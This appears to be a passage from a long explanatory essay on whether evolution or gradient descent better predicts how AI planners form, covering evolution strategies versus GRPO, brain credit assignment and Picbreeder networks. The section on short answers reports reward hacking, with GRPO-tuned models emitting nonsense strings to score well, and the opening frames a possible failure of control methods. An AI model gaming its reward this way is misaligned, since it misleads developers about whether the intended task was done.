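Pope's 2023 essay was mainly about the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and methods for controlling it fail. Some writers expect one because human abilities grew so suddenly. Pope replied that this growth had an unusual cause, which was that culture began to preserve what people learned in their lifetimes instead of letting it be lost when they died. AI developers don't throw away billions of steps of learning after each update, so they can't get a similar jump by starting to preserve it.

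The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, found the conclusion far too strong. Mowshowitz argued that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, people would have taken that as evidence for steady progress in AI, so the opposite history must be evidence against it. He also questioned why a learned optimizer would need billions of times as much optimization as the process that produced it, when being better at the relevant tasks should be enough.

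Pope answered that an event supports a hypothesis only if the event was more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Pope thinks a sudden jump was almost certain once humans had culture, whether or not AI has any similar tendency, so the jump is almost no evidence about AI.

The same test works for the origin of planners. Suppose two hypotheses seem equally likely at first, one that sparse selection strongly favours planners and another that sparseness makes no difference. If a planning species had a 90% chance of evolving under the first and a 60% chance under the second, its existence raises the probability of the first from 50% to 60%. If frequent lifetime learning would have produced planners anyway, the second figure might be 85%, and the probability would rise only to about 51%. Mowshowitz is right that the existence of planners is still evidence for the first hypothesis,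 but it is very weak evidence if Pope's account is correct, and nobody has a reliable way of estimating the two percentages.

A commenter on Pope's essay later asked whether long chains of thought, in which a language model works through a problem in text before answering, make the comparison with evolution better again. The reward arrives only at the end of the chain, much as selection depends on how many offspring an animal has over its whole life. Another commenter pointed out that gradient descent can use the contents of the chain to update the model, whereas an animal's experiences don't enter its offspring's genes, and that the model doesn't start from scratch after each chain. This kind of training combines an infrequent reward with a separate correction for every weight. Evolution doesn't do this, and perhaps the brain doesn't either.

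### One signal for all synapses, or a separate one for each

Pope's figure of 1.2 billion updates measures how often the brain changes but not how precisely each change is targeted. A brain could update twice a second and still send the same learning signal to every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Its credit assignment would then lack detail, and human learning would be less like gradient descent than shard theory's comparison suggests.

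Part of the brain's reward system does look like a broadcast. Many dopamine neurons fire faster than usual when a reward is better than expected and slower when it is worse. In rats, a single one of these neurons can reach tens of thousands of cells in the striatum. A standard model of how synapses use the signal is

Δw = η·e·δ,

where w is the strength of the synapse, δ is the reward minus the expected reward, and e is a temporary trace of how active the synapse has recently been. Every synapse receives the same δ, but the trace differs, so inactive synapses stay as they are.

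Udell suggests that the innate circuitry might assign credit coarsely, by strengthening whatever computations ran in the 30 seconds before a reward, except those already running before that. Many of these computations would only produce irrelevant twitches. Over many rewards, though, the useful computations would be strengthened more consistently than the irrelevant ones, just as selection consistently favors a helpful gene across many bodies.

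Suppose half of a baby's attempts to get juice succeed, and a broadcast signal adds 1 to each recently active connection after a success and subtracts 1 after a failure. A useful connection is active before 90% of successes and 10% of failures, while an irrelevant one is active half the time in either case. After 100 attempts, the useful connection has gained 45 − 5 = 40 on average, and an irrelevant one has gained 0, give or take 7. That difference is enough to identify the useful connection if there are only a few irrelevant ones. Among a million, however, the largest gain by chance is about 34. After 400 attempts, the useful connection has gained 160 on average, and the largest chance gain is about 67. A broadcast signal can therefore work, but the number of connections in a brain makes it slow, and a baby doesn't seem to need millions of attempts.

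Gradient descent avoids this problem, but neurons can't easily carry out backpropagation. In the three-weight network, correcting the hidden unit required multiplying the output error by the weight c, which meant using a forward connection in reverse. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, so the brain would need separate feedback connections that somehow match the forward ones. The match may not have to be exact, since small artificial networks can learn even when the feedback weights are random.

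The neuroscientists who contrasted scalar and vector teaching signals found evidence in mice that some credit is more specific than a broadcast. They used a brain-computer interface to connect two groups of four or five neighbouring neurons to a display. Activity in one group turned a pattern towards a target, and activity in the other turned it away. The mice received a reward when the pattern reached the target. Signals related to reward and error appeared in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive inputs, and their sign depended on which group a neuron belonged to. The signals also predicted how each neuron's activity would change with learning, and disrupting them impaired the learning.

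A single broadcast couldn't by itself push neighbouring cells in opposite directions like this. But the experiment involved about ten chosen neurons at a time and found signals for individual neurons, which have thousands of synapses each, so it doesn't show that the brain computes anything as complete as a gradient. Learning by prediction might also provide detailed feedback, since a guess about what the eyes will see next can be wrong in thousands of separate places.

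The human brain therefore seems to fall between the two processes. Its feedback is far more frequent than natural selection's and at least partly specific to individual neurons, but probably less precise than backpropagation. If such a brain learns to plan, rare scoring isn't necessary for a planner to form. It is harder to tell from this example whether coarse scoring helps, because dopamine's broadcast and the more specific signals operate together.

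### Training as selective breeding

In 2026, the argument over Yudkowsky and Soares's book led to another comparison, between AI training and dog breeding. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and where they live, much as developers choose a model's rewards and data. Parents lack this control because they can't redesign the reward circuits in their child's brain. But breeders must wait for useful variants and judge whole animals, whereas gradient descent corrects each weight. Training is therefore like breeding in who sets the goal, but like lifetime learning in how precise the corrections are.

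Dog breeding also tests the idea that whole-organism selection favours general machinery. Many pointer puppies freeze and point at game birds before anyone has trained them, and young border collies often crouch and stare at sheep. Breeders produced these narrow, contextual behaviours within a few centuries by selecting whole dogs, working through the same kind of small genome that is supposed to favour general solutions. They could do this because they selected for the particular behaviour they wanted, whereas natural selection favours anything that increases an animal's number of offspring, which can happen in many ways.

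## Language models tuned by whole-model scores and by gradients

Language models allow a closer comparison of selection and gradients than dog breeding and AI development do. Breeders and developers work on such different material that comparing their results reveals little about credit assignment. With language models, researchers can take one trained model and a task with right and wrong answers, then tune the model separately by scoring whole altered copies of it and by using gradients. Since 2025, several groups have done this with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

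### One round of evolution strategies

The method that scores whole copies is evolution strategies. Its original version, from 1965, compared one parent with one altered offspring and kept the better of the two, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, recount. Newer versions average over many altered copies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a deliberately plain version to every parameter of models with billions of them. One round has five steps:

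1. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N. Each list has one entry per parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make copy i by adding σ·εᵢ to the model's parameters, θ. The number σ sets the size of the noise.
3. Give every copy the same training problems, and let Rᵢ be copy i's average reward.
4. Rescale the rewards to Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).
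5. Move the parameters by the average of the noise lists, each multiplied by its Z, and discard the copies.

The last step, with step size α, is

θ_new = θ + (α/N)·(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N).

Suppose three copies get 40%, 50% and 60% of the problems right. Their Z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update adds a little of the third copy's noise, subtracts a little of the first's and leaves out the second's. The procedure does not measure what any single weight contributed to the score. The sum is a covariance between scores and changes, like the first term of the Price equation, but the next round starts from an averaged model that was not one of the scored copies.

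A computer can regenerate each noise list from a short random seed, so it doesn't need to store billions of random numbers for every copy. The method also saves a lot of memory by not running backpropagation. In Qiu and colleagues' version, each copy always picks its most probable next token, so the only randomness is in the weights.

### How much of each step is noise

Each noise list has a part that points along the true gradient and a part that points sideways. If the reward changes linearly with the weights, a copy's Z is how far it moved along the gradient, positive for uphill and negative for downhill. A negative Z reverses the copy's noise, so every copy pushes the update uphill, while the sideways parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. Dailey and colleagues calculate that the average uphill movement is α and the typical sideways movement is α·√((d − 1)/N), where d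 is the number of parameters.

The alignment between the update and the gradient is therefore roughly √(N/d), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 10,000 copies and a million parameters, the alignment is 0.1. With 30 copies and seven billion parameters, it is about 0.00007, so the update moves some 15,000 units sideways for each unit uphill. Quadrupling the number of copies only halves this ratio.

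The early experiments used small networks and large populations. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks for video games and control tasks, with results comparable to reinforcement learning. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) trained an image-style network of about three million parameters and found that a large enough population could approach ordinary gradient training. Such and colleagues (2017) trained networks of up to about four million parameters using only mutation and selection. Lehman and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained with evolution strategies tolerated random changes to their weights better than networks trained in other ways, because the method raises the average score of a neighbourhood of networks. Qiu and colleagues, who review this work, put its populations at 10,000 or more, though Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues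 (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the largest in Salimans's study as 1,440. Given either figure, few people would have tried to train a model a thousand times larger with only 30 copies.

### Outcome rewards and policy gradients

The gradient method in these comparisons doesn't get better feedback, since outcome reward gives it only a 1 or a 0 for each complete answer. It uses a policy gradient, which differentiates the probability of the answer instead of the reward:

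gradient of average reward = average of [R(y) × gradient of log π(y)],

where y is an answer and π(y) is the model's probability of writing it. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one mark multiplies the correction for every token.

The usual version for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO rescales their rewards as in step 4 above. If two of eight answers are right, every token in the right answers gets +1.73 and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.58. GRPO also limits how much changing a token's probability can raise the training objective in one update. When all eight answers get the same mark, the model learns nothing from them, as also happens with evolution strategies when all copies score alike.

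GRPO and evolution strategies both try random variations and see which ones succeed. GRPO varies the words, then uses backpropagation to work out how each weight affected them, while evolution strategies vary the weights and don't need backpropagation. In evolution strategies, a changed weight acts on every token of every answer before that copy of the model is scored. With 200 problems and 500-token answers, that is 100,000 tokens. A gene similarly acts over a long period before natural selection can favor or remove it.

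Scoring whole copies also discards information. In the main experiment of Qiu and colleagues, 30 copies each answered 200 problems in each of 500 rounds, for 3 million answers in all. If each answer is marked right or wrong, a copy's score can take 201 values and carries less than 8 bits, so the whole run supplies at most about 115,000 bits. GRPO keeps a separate mark for each answer, so 3 million answers could supply up to 3 million bits. Given this loss of information and the sideways movement, evolution strategies should perform much worse than GRPO.

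Long answers, however, favour methods that explore weights. Qiu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues (2019), in which the difficulty of exploration grows with the square of the number of parameters for weights and with the fourth power of the number of steps for actions. Each token a language model generates is a step with its own random choice, and the reward at the end depends on all of these choices.

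### The Countdown results

The main experiment used Countdown, an arithmetic task in which the model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on 200 problems and tested them on 2,000 others. The gradient runs used GRPO, its variant Dr. GRPO, and the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). All the methods had the same total number of marked answers.

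| Model (billions of parameters) | Before tuning | Best gradient run | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5) | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5) | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 (3) | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7) | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2 (1) | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

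Evolution strategies did best on every model, using the same settings throughout. But the gradient results depended on the software. On the smallest Qwen model, GRPO reached 0.5% with the older implementation and 13.0% with the newer one. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the best gradient run with the older implementation reached 32.5%, which would have made evolution strategies' lead 28 points instead of 17. Qiu and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings per model with the older implementation and used standard settings with the newer one. Part of the lead may therefore reflect how well the gradient methods were implemented and tuned, although working without careful engineering is an advantage in itself.

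The lead was smaller in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), which tuned a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Countdown, evolution strategies reached 78.6% after 300 rounds, and GRPO reached 74.5%. Evolution strategies also led by 1.5 to 5.2 points on mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After only 100 rounds, they trailed on chemistry, 68.1% to 74.9%.

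Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found it competitive with published models that other groups had tuned with gradients. This is weaker evidence because they had no separate validation set and used scores on the test benchmarks to choose which saved versions to report. On small Sudoku puzzles, their method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 2.5% to 69.5%, but they didn't run a gradient method on the same puzzles.

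Sarkar and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO at equal time and hardware, instead of an equal number of answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor (GPU), their version of evolution strategies reached 35% on Countdown, while GRPO reached 23%. Because their method doesn't use backpropagation, it left enough memory to generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. This is a good practical advantage, but it gives little reason to expect different mechanisms inside the model.

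### Short answers and varied answers

Qiu and colleagues looked for a difference in behaviour by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer briefly. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|.

The reward didn't depend on whether the answer was right, and the training set had just two questions, one of which was 3 + 5. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. This is reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designer didn't want. A larger penalty prevented it. Evolution strategies had no penalty, yet they produced no such nonsense in any reported run, and their final rewards varied much less between runs.

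Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hack usually works only in a small region of weight space. Evolution strategies optimise the average reward over a neighbourhood of weights, so they tend to miss such regions. This seems plausible for nonsense symbols, but the evidence is four runs per setting and eight test questions, and a hack that still worked when the weights were perturbed should survive like any other solution. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to train models to recognise which trivia questions they could answer. Rewarding only this self-knowledge would have allowed such a hack, because a model could answer everything wrongly and always admit ignorance. They therefore rewarded correct answers as well, rather than relying on the training method to prevent this.

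Another difference appears when a model may try a problem several times. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model wrote n answers to a problem and c were right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. The first has the better pass@1, at 50%, and its pass@10 is also 50%. The second model's pass@10 is over 99%.

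In *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues compared tuning by gradients with tuning by evolution strategies on mathematics, using models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On a set of school-level word problems, gradient-tuned models usually did better when allowed one answer per problem. The two methods were typically even at two answers, and evolution strategies did better with more. Given enough answers, the untuned Qwen-2.5 models overtook the versions tuned with gradients, but never those tuned with evolution strategies. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to the policy gradient, which keeps raising the probability of answers that already succeed until rarer correct solutions almost never appear.

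That narrowing is consistent with dense credit strengthening particular habits. But pass@k counts solved problems, and a model could solve more of them by using either a better general method or more narrow tricks. A model that tuning changed less would also keep more of its original variety.

### How thirty copies can be enough

Sideways movement does harm only if the reward falls in the directions it takes. Dailey and colleagues express this as a gain and a penalty. If the scores are accurate and the noise is small, the expected improvement per round is approximately

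α‖g‖ − (α²/2N)·(sum of the curvatures),

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the gradient and curvature is how sharply the reward bends downwards in each direction. The number of copies appears only in the penalty.

In an invented example, the steepness is 1, some directions have a curvature of 1, and the rest are flat. With 30 copies and α = 0.0005, the gain is 0.0005. A thousand curved directions would reduce that gain by less than 1%, and the model would keep improving with up to about 120,000 of them. If all seven billion directions had a curvature of 1, the penalty would be about 29, enough to wreck the model in a single round.

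The fine-tuning landscape of pretrained language models appears to be flat in most directions. Hoy and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues (2026), who found that it curves in relatively few directions, and Hoy and colleagues' own measurements agree. If every direction were flat, the weights would take a random walk and end up about √(α²Td/N) from their starting point after T rounds. For T = 100 rounds, N = 30 copies, α = 0.00075 and d = four billion parameters, this gives 87. The measured distance after training on Countdown was 87.3, so almost all of the movement was noise that the model could tolerate.

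Pretraining may not be essential to this. Dailey and colleagues also trained a small image network on handwritten digits from random weights, using 16 copies of the 60,000-parameter network. But that network is over 100,000 times smaller than the language models, and its alignment with the gradient was about 0.016, hundreds of times better than theirs.

Their main finding is that a 7-billion-parameter model learning Sudoku kept improving even after practically every altered copy was worse than the model it came from. A ridge that climbs gently to the north, with steep slopes on both sides, shows how this can happen. A random step of fixed length goes mostly sideways and loses height, but a step that also goes slightly north loses a little less. Subtracting the average score removes the loss that all the copies share, and averaging their noise cancels much of the sideways movement.

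Dailey and colleagues tested whether bad copies still carry information by scaling the same 300 random changes up and down. The ranking of the changes at large sizes partly matched their ranking at small sizes. Learning was slower with noise small enough to produce some copies better than the parent, because small changes make the score vary erratically. Following only the best of the 30 copies, with its change scaled down to the size of a normal update, worked less well than following the average.

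Keeping only the best offspring would fail here, because even the best one scores worse than its parent. Whitelam and colleagues' strict procedure would reject all 30 copies. Evolution strategies use a sparse score, as natural selection does, but their success in language models depends on an averaging step that lets a parent improve even when none of its offspring is better. Because of that step, they imitate the evolution of a species rather poorly, though they are still a good test of whole-model scoring.

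### What changes in the weights, and what the model forgets

Similar accuracy can come from very different changes to the weights. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, GRPO moved the weights a total distance of 1.0 from the original, while evolution strategies moved them 87. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, and evolution strategies left about 4%. The two changes were in nearly perpendicular directions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also reports that GRPO's changes were close to 95% sparse, while evolution strategies made dense and far larger changes.

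The random walk accounts for nearly all of the difference in distance, and it would make the directions perpendicular even if the useful parts of the changes were the same, so these measurements don't prove that the two methods build different mechanisms. Hoy and colleagues also tested models on the straight line between the two solutions and found no sharp fall in accuracy along it. In their self-knowledge experiment, Park and colleagues selectively replaced weight changes and traced the gains to a sparse subset of the largest changes. The useful part of an update from evolution strategies may therefore be quite concentrated too, even though the update contains a great deal of noise.

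The noise is sometimes harmful. Hoy and colleagues used evolution strategies and GRPO to train the same model on four tasks in turn. With 300 rounds per task, evolution strategies caused a pronounced loss of earlier skills. With 100 rounds, their average Countdown score fell from 75% to 65%, though it varied a lot between runs, while GRPO's stayed near 70%. On a broad test of general knowledge, evolution strategies lost 3.7 points and GRPO gained 0.8. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

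Countdown's score does not correct a weight change that has no effect on Countdown, even if the change makes the model worse at chemistry. Genes drift in a similar way when selection no longer acts on them. GRPO mostly avoids this because it does not change weights that had no influence on the sampled words. In this setting, the dense method therefore makes more targeted changes than the sparse method, which spreads side effects widely.

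The wide changes may also have a benefit. After training on Countdown and mathematics, but before any training on chemistry, the models tuned by evolution strategies had risen from 64% to 69% on chemistry questions, while GRPO's average had slipped from 63% to 62%. This is the closest these experiments come to supporting the idea that whole-model scores favour general improvements. However, reading comprehension showed no such gain, and five points on one task is weak evidence that could come from something as simple as laying out answers better.

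### Training a language model without gradients

All the language models so far had already learned from enormous amounts of text by gradient descent before evolution strategies adjusted them. If these models have any mechanism for planning, gradient descent probably produced most of it. The comparison therefore can't show which process is more likely to produce a planner from scratch.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights by whole-model scores alone. To make this practical, they simplified the random noise added to each copy's weights. Altering a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights normally takes about 16.8 million random numbers per copy. They instead drew two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplied every entry of one by every entry of the other. Kaya and Hashemi calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) that this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance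 of the update at that width when the reward is close to linear.

The network had six layers and learned to predict text one character at a time. Each copy got a single score for its predictions over a stretch of 100 characters, so credit was assigned less precisely than in ordinary pretraining, though the data were as rich. With 1,048,576 copies, the test error was 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a network of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation on batches of the same size. The population of 1,048,576 needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation, and a population of two had a far higher test error.

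This shows that gradients aren't strictly necessary for pretraining. The comparison is imperfect, because the two networks had different architectures and the gradient run used plain stochastic gradient descent, which developers seldom choose for such models. Both networks were also very weak. Good language models achieve less than 1 bit per character, so these two had probably learned little beyond which characters tend to follow which, and it wouldn't make sense to look for a planner in either.

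A population of 30 copies could improve a model that already solved some problems, or was close to solving them, but building even crude language skill from scratch took a very large population. The amount of information alone doesn't explain the difference. The 115,000 bits in a Countdown run come to about 14 kilobytes, which is ample for a planner as compact as Jolley and Channon's nine-weight filter. But a score can strengthen a planner only if some copies plan better than others.

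Countdown does reward a kind of search, which the model carries out in its written answer. Qiu and colleagues print an example in which the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, after 400 rounds, has to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. The model lists combinations and compares each result with the target. Its first attempt, 49 + 41 − 73, is correct, but it miscalculates 49 + 41 as 80 and rejects the answer. Several attempts later it tries the same sum rearranged, 49 − (73 − 41), gets 17 and checks it. The untuned model already solved one problem in ten, so the 500 rounds of tuning may mostly have made an existing, error-prone search more reliable.

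## Picbreeder images and randomly sampled networks

Since those language models all started from gradient descent, a better test of whether the search method shapes a network's internal workings would compare networks that behave identically but come from entirely separate searches. Visitors to the picture-breeding website Picbreeder evolved networks that draw images, without using gradients, and researchers later used gradient descent to train networks that draw the same images in a very different way. In other experiments, researchers sample networks at random until one fits the data, and some of the results suggest that the search method hardly matters.

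### Breeding a skull

Each Picbreeder image has its own small neural network, which computes the colour of every pixel from the pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre. A visitor saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated and crossed their networks to make the next generation. This is whole-organism selection because visitors judged complete images, not individual weights. They could also publish an image for others to breed further. The mutations came from the NEAT algorithm, which starts with tiny networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection.

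In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied three Picbreeder images: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each image's evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. Then they replaced its weights with random ones and used 100,000 steps of gradient descent to make it reproduce all 65,536 pixels of the image. The trained network's skull looks the same as the evolved one.

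The only input is a position in the image, so a researcher can draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network produces irregular patterns for 12 layers, and the two halves match only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. They call the trained networks' organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate pieces handle what should be one concept, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull,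 and entangled because features that should be independent, such as the apple's size and its stem, change together. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such networks, possibly including large language models. Their hypothesis is close to the claim that dense credit builds bundles of contextual heuristics, with one rule for the left of the skull and another for the right.

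Combinations of neurons might have hidden a tidy structure, so the researchers looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and changed groups of weights in random directions. The trained skull network still seemed disorganised, and so did networks with a more conventional type of neuron. But the researchers judged all this by eye and printed selected examples, although they also released the full set.

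In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues slightly changed each non-zero weight and used an AI model to judge whether the resulting image still showed the same object. They scored each network by the percentage of weights that passed this test. The highest scores, apparently those of the evolved networks, were 63% for the skull, 86% for the butterfly and 57% for the apple. Networks trained by gradient descent and then pruned with three standard methods scored zero. However, a weight that barely affects the image also passes, so the score measures robustness as much as meaningful control.

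### Choosers, targets and growth

The evolved and trained networks differ in much more than how credit was assigned to their weights. People chose the evolved pictures, and people like symmetry. They also chose repeatedly from mutated offspring. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that this favours networks whose mutations produce varied, appealing pictures. A lineage whose offspring are mostly smears gives visitors little to choose from. Gradient descent in the skull experiment scored only the current picture, so a network gained nothing if its mutated versions would also have produced good pictures.

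In 2026, Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human visitors who chose the images (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*). They set out to recreate the conditions that led to open-ended discovery, not the quality of the networks' internal structure. The AI models learned from human pictures and text, so replacing the visitors doesn't fully remove human taste.

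Picbreeder also had no fixed target. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, had already tested how much this mattered. They used the same algorithm to evolve six Picbreeder images again, this time automatically selecting the networks whose output best matched the target image. They did 20 runs for each image, with up to 30,000 generations of 150 networks each.

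| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average connections in successful runs | Connections in the Picbreeder original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shape | 14 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | none succeeded | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | none succeeded | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | none succeeded | 57 |

The original skull took 74 generations. Its ancestors included shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which a score for resembling a skull would have rejected. Gradient descent could reproduce the skull as a fixed target, but selection couldn't. Woolley and Stanley argue that a fixed target rewards small patches that each improve the match, and that these patches accumulate into a bloated network. They measured the networks' size, and a large network isn't necessarily a fractured one, but their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that whole-organism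 scores are enough to produce elegant structure.

The failures are less surprising given that Picbreeder visitors never had to make a skull. They found thousands of interesting images, and the researchers then picked some of the best. Woolley and Stanley point out that a person would also find it virtually impossible to breed that particular skull again from scratch. Natural selection is like Picbreeder in that the human brain was never its target.

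Another difference is that the evolved networks grew. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, so the later features developed in a network that was already symmetric. Gradient descent had to train all the layers at once from random weights. Growth may well have helped, but it wasn't enough alone, because Woolley and Stanley's networks also grew and still became bloated.

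Three images are also a small sample. Each came from an evolved network, so a tidy way of drawing it must exist, but the same isn't guaranteed for photographs. Do and colleagues applied their method to other images and found only partial structure in a scene with several objects, and weaker structure in natural scenes.

### Better structure from gradient descent

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can produce more of this structure with some help. Kumar and colleagues tried it on the skull's original evolved wiring, and all three attempts got stuck before drawing the skull. Do and colleagues kept the specialised wiring in the layered version and retrained the remaining weights. With suitable settings, many neurons had symmetric patterns, though not reliably.

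Do and colleagues also developed a way to find good wiring without an evolved original. Their method removes neurons that nearly duplicate others in the same layer, retrains the network, and repeats. In one case it reduced 5,477 weights to 343. In the resulting networks, 5% to 28% of the weights passed the weight test, depending on the image and the optimiser. These scores are well above zero but far below the apparent scores of the evolved networks. The best number of layers was different for each image. When they trained one network to draw all three images, the tidy structure disappeared. This counts against the hope that more varied data would automatically unify a network, although training on three unrelated images is a poor substitute for training on thousands of pictures of skulls.

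Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They added a second network that takes the activity of one neuron across all 65,536 pixels, compresses it to two numbers and reconstructs the original pattern from them. The main network is trained to draw the butterfly while keeping the reconstruction error low. Since symmetric patterns are easier to compress, its neurons became much more regular.

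The butterfly result shows only that gradient descent can produce regularity when the objective rewards it. The same method also helped on a task with a measurable result, division modulo 97, which uses arithmetic where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. Small networks often memorise the training problems and learn to solve new ones only much later, a delay called "grokking". With the extra objective, the typical network reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with a standard penalty on large weights. That count excludes the work of training the second network. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that tidy structure might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, and these results are good evidence that it doesn't always. Sheppard's coauthors include Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the original comparison, so the study wasn't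 an attempt by sceptics to explain away the skull result.

Lehman and Stanley tested whether the internal differences affect later learning. They repeatedly trained networks on a variation of part of a pattern and then back to the original, and checked whether this damaged the rest of the pattern. The evolved picture networks forgot substantially less than networks trained to produce the same output.

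A simpler version of their experiment used the function y = |x|, which has the same slope on both sides of zero apart from the sign. A network can compute it as

y = k·(max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0)),

where one weight, k, controls both sides. If training on positive values raises k from 1 to 1.1, the negative side changes to match. Returning k to 1 restores both. A more typical trained network has no such weight, and corrections for the positive side can damage the negative one.

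A network with two separate slope weights would also avoid the damage, because training on one side would leave the other unchanged. The test therefore detects entanglement more directly than duplication. Lehman and Stanley found that a large enough change in the target slope could break the symmetry of unified networks. With smaller changes, ordinary gradient descent preserved their unified structure, which it had rarely found when starting from random weights.

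### Networks drawn at random

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew complete sets of weights at random and kept those that fitted the training data. These networks did about as well on new examples as ones trained by gradient descent, which suggests that gradient descent is not the main reason networks generalise. The researchers proposed that, among all the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't. This became known as the volume hypothesis.

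A network with 100 weights, each set to −1, 0 or 1, illustrates the hypothesis. If a simple rule needs particular values for only ten weights, the other 90 can take any value, so 3⁹⁰ networks implement it. A memorised solution that depends on 40 weights leaves only 60 free, so 3⁶⁰ networks implement it. A random draw is therefore about 200 trillion times as likely to find the simple rule as this particular memorised solution. There may be many more ways to memorise the data, but they would have to be extremely numerous to outweigh this difference.

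An earlier study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), compared how often gradient descent and random sampling each arrive at a given function, defined by its answers to a set of test questions. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and the functions that random sampling favoured also dominated the results of training. The researchers concluded that gradient descent isn't the main source of the bias towards simple functions, though details such as the batch size have smaller effects. Their estimates for random sampling depended on strong assumptions, including that the networks were infinitely wide.

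In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) traced the bias towards simple functions to the network's architecture. They could reproduce Chiang's result with a different measure of error, but not with an architecture they had designed to lack this bias. So a random network that fit the data would generalise only if its architecture also made simple functions common.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, disagreed with Chiang and colleagues about how well random sampling works. They made the comparison fairer by discarding trained networks that still made errors on the training data. Randomly sampled networks generalised worse than trained ones, and making the networks wider helped only gradient descent. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier agreement between the two methods to how Chiang and colleagues set the initial weights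 and scaled the error.

These experiments used few training examples because guessing soon becomes impractical as more are added. A random set of yes-or-no answers has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching 32 labels. Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation methods from physics to study much larger datasets. In many of their tests, the most common networks that fitted the data generalised as well as carefully trained ones, or better. In one test, the advantage disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

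In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 parameters whose weights could only be −1 or 1. Their program moved between networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and became less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. They used its path to estimate how many networks had each combination. For their basic architecture, both methods improved with more data.

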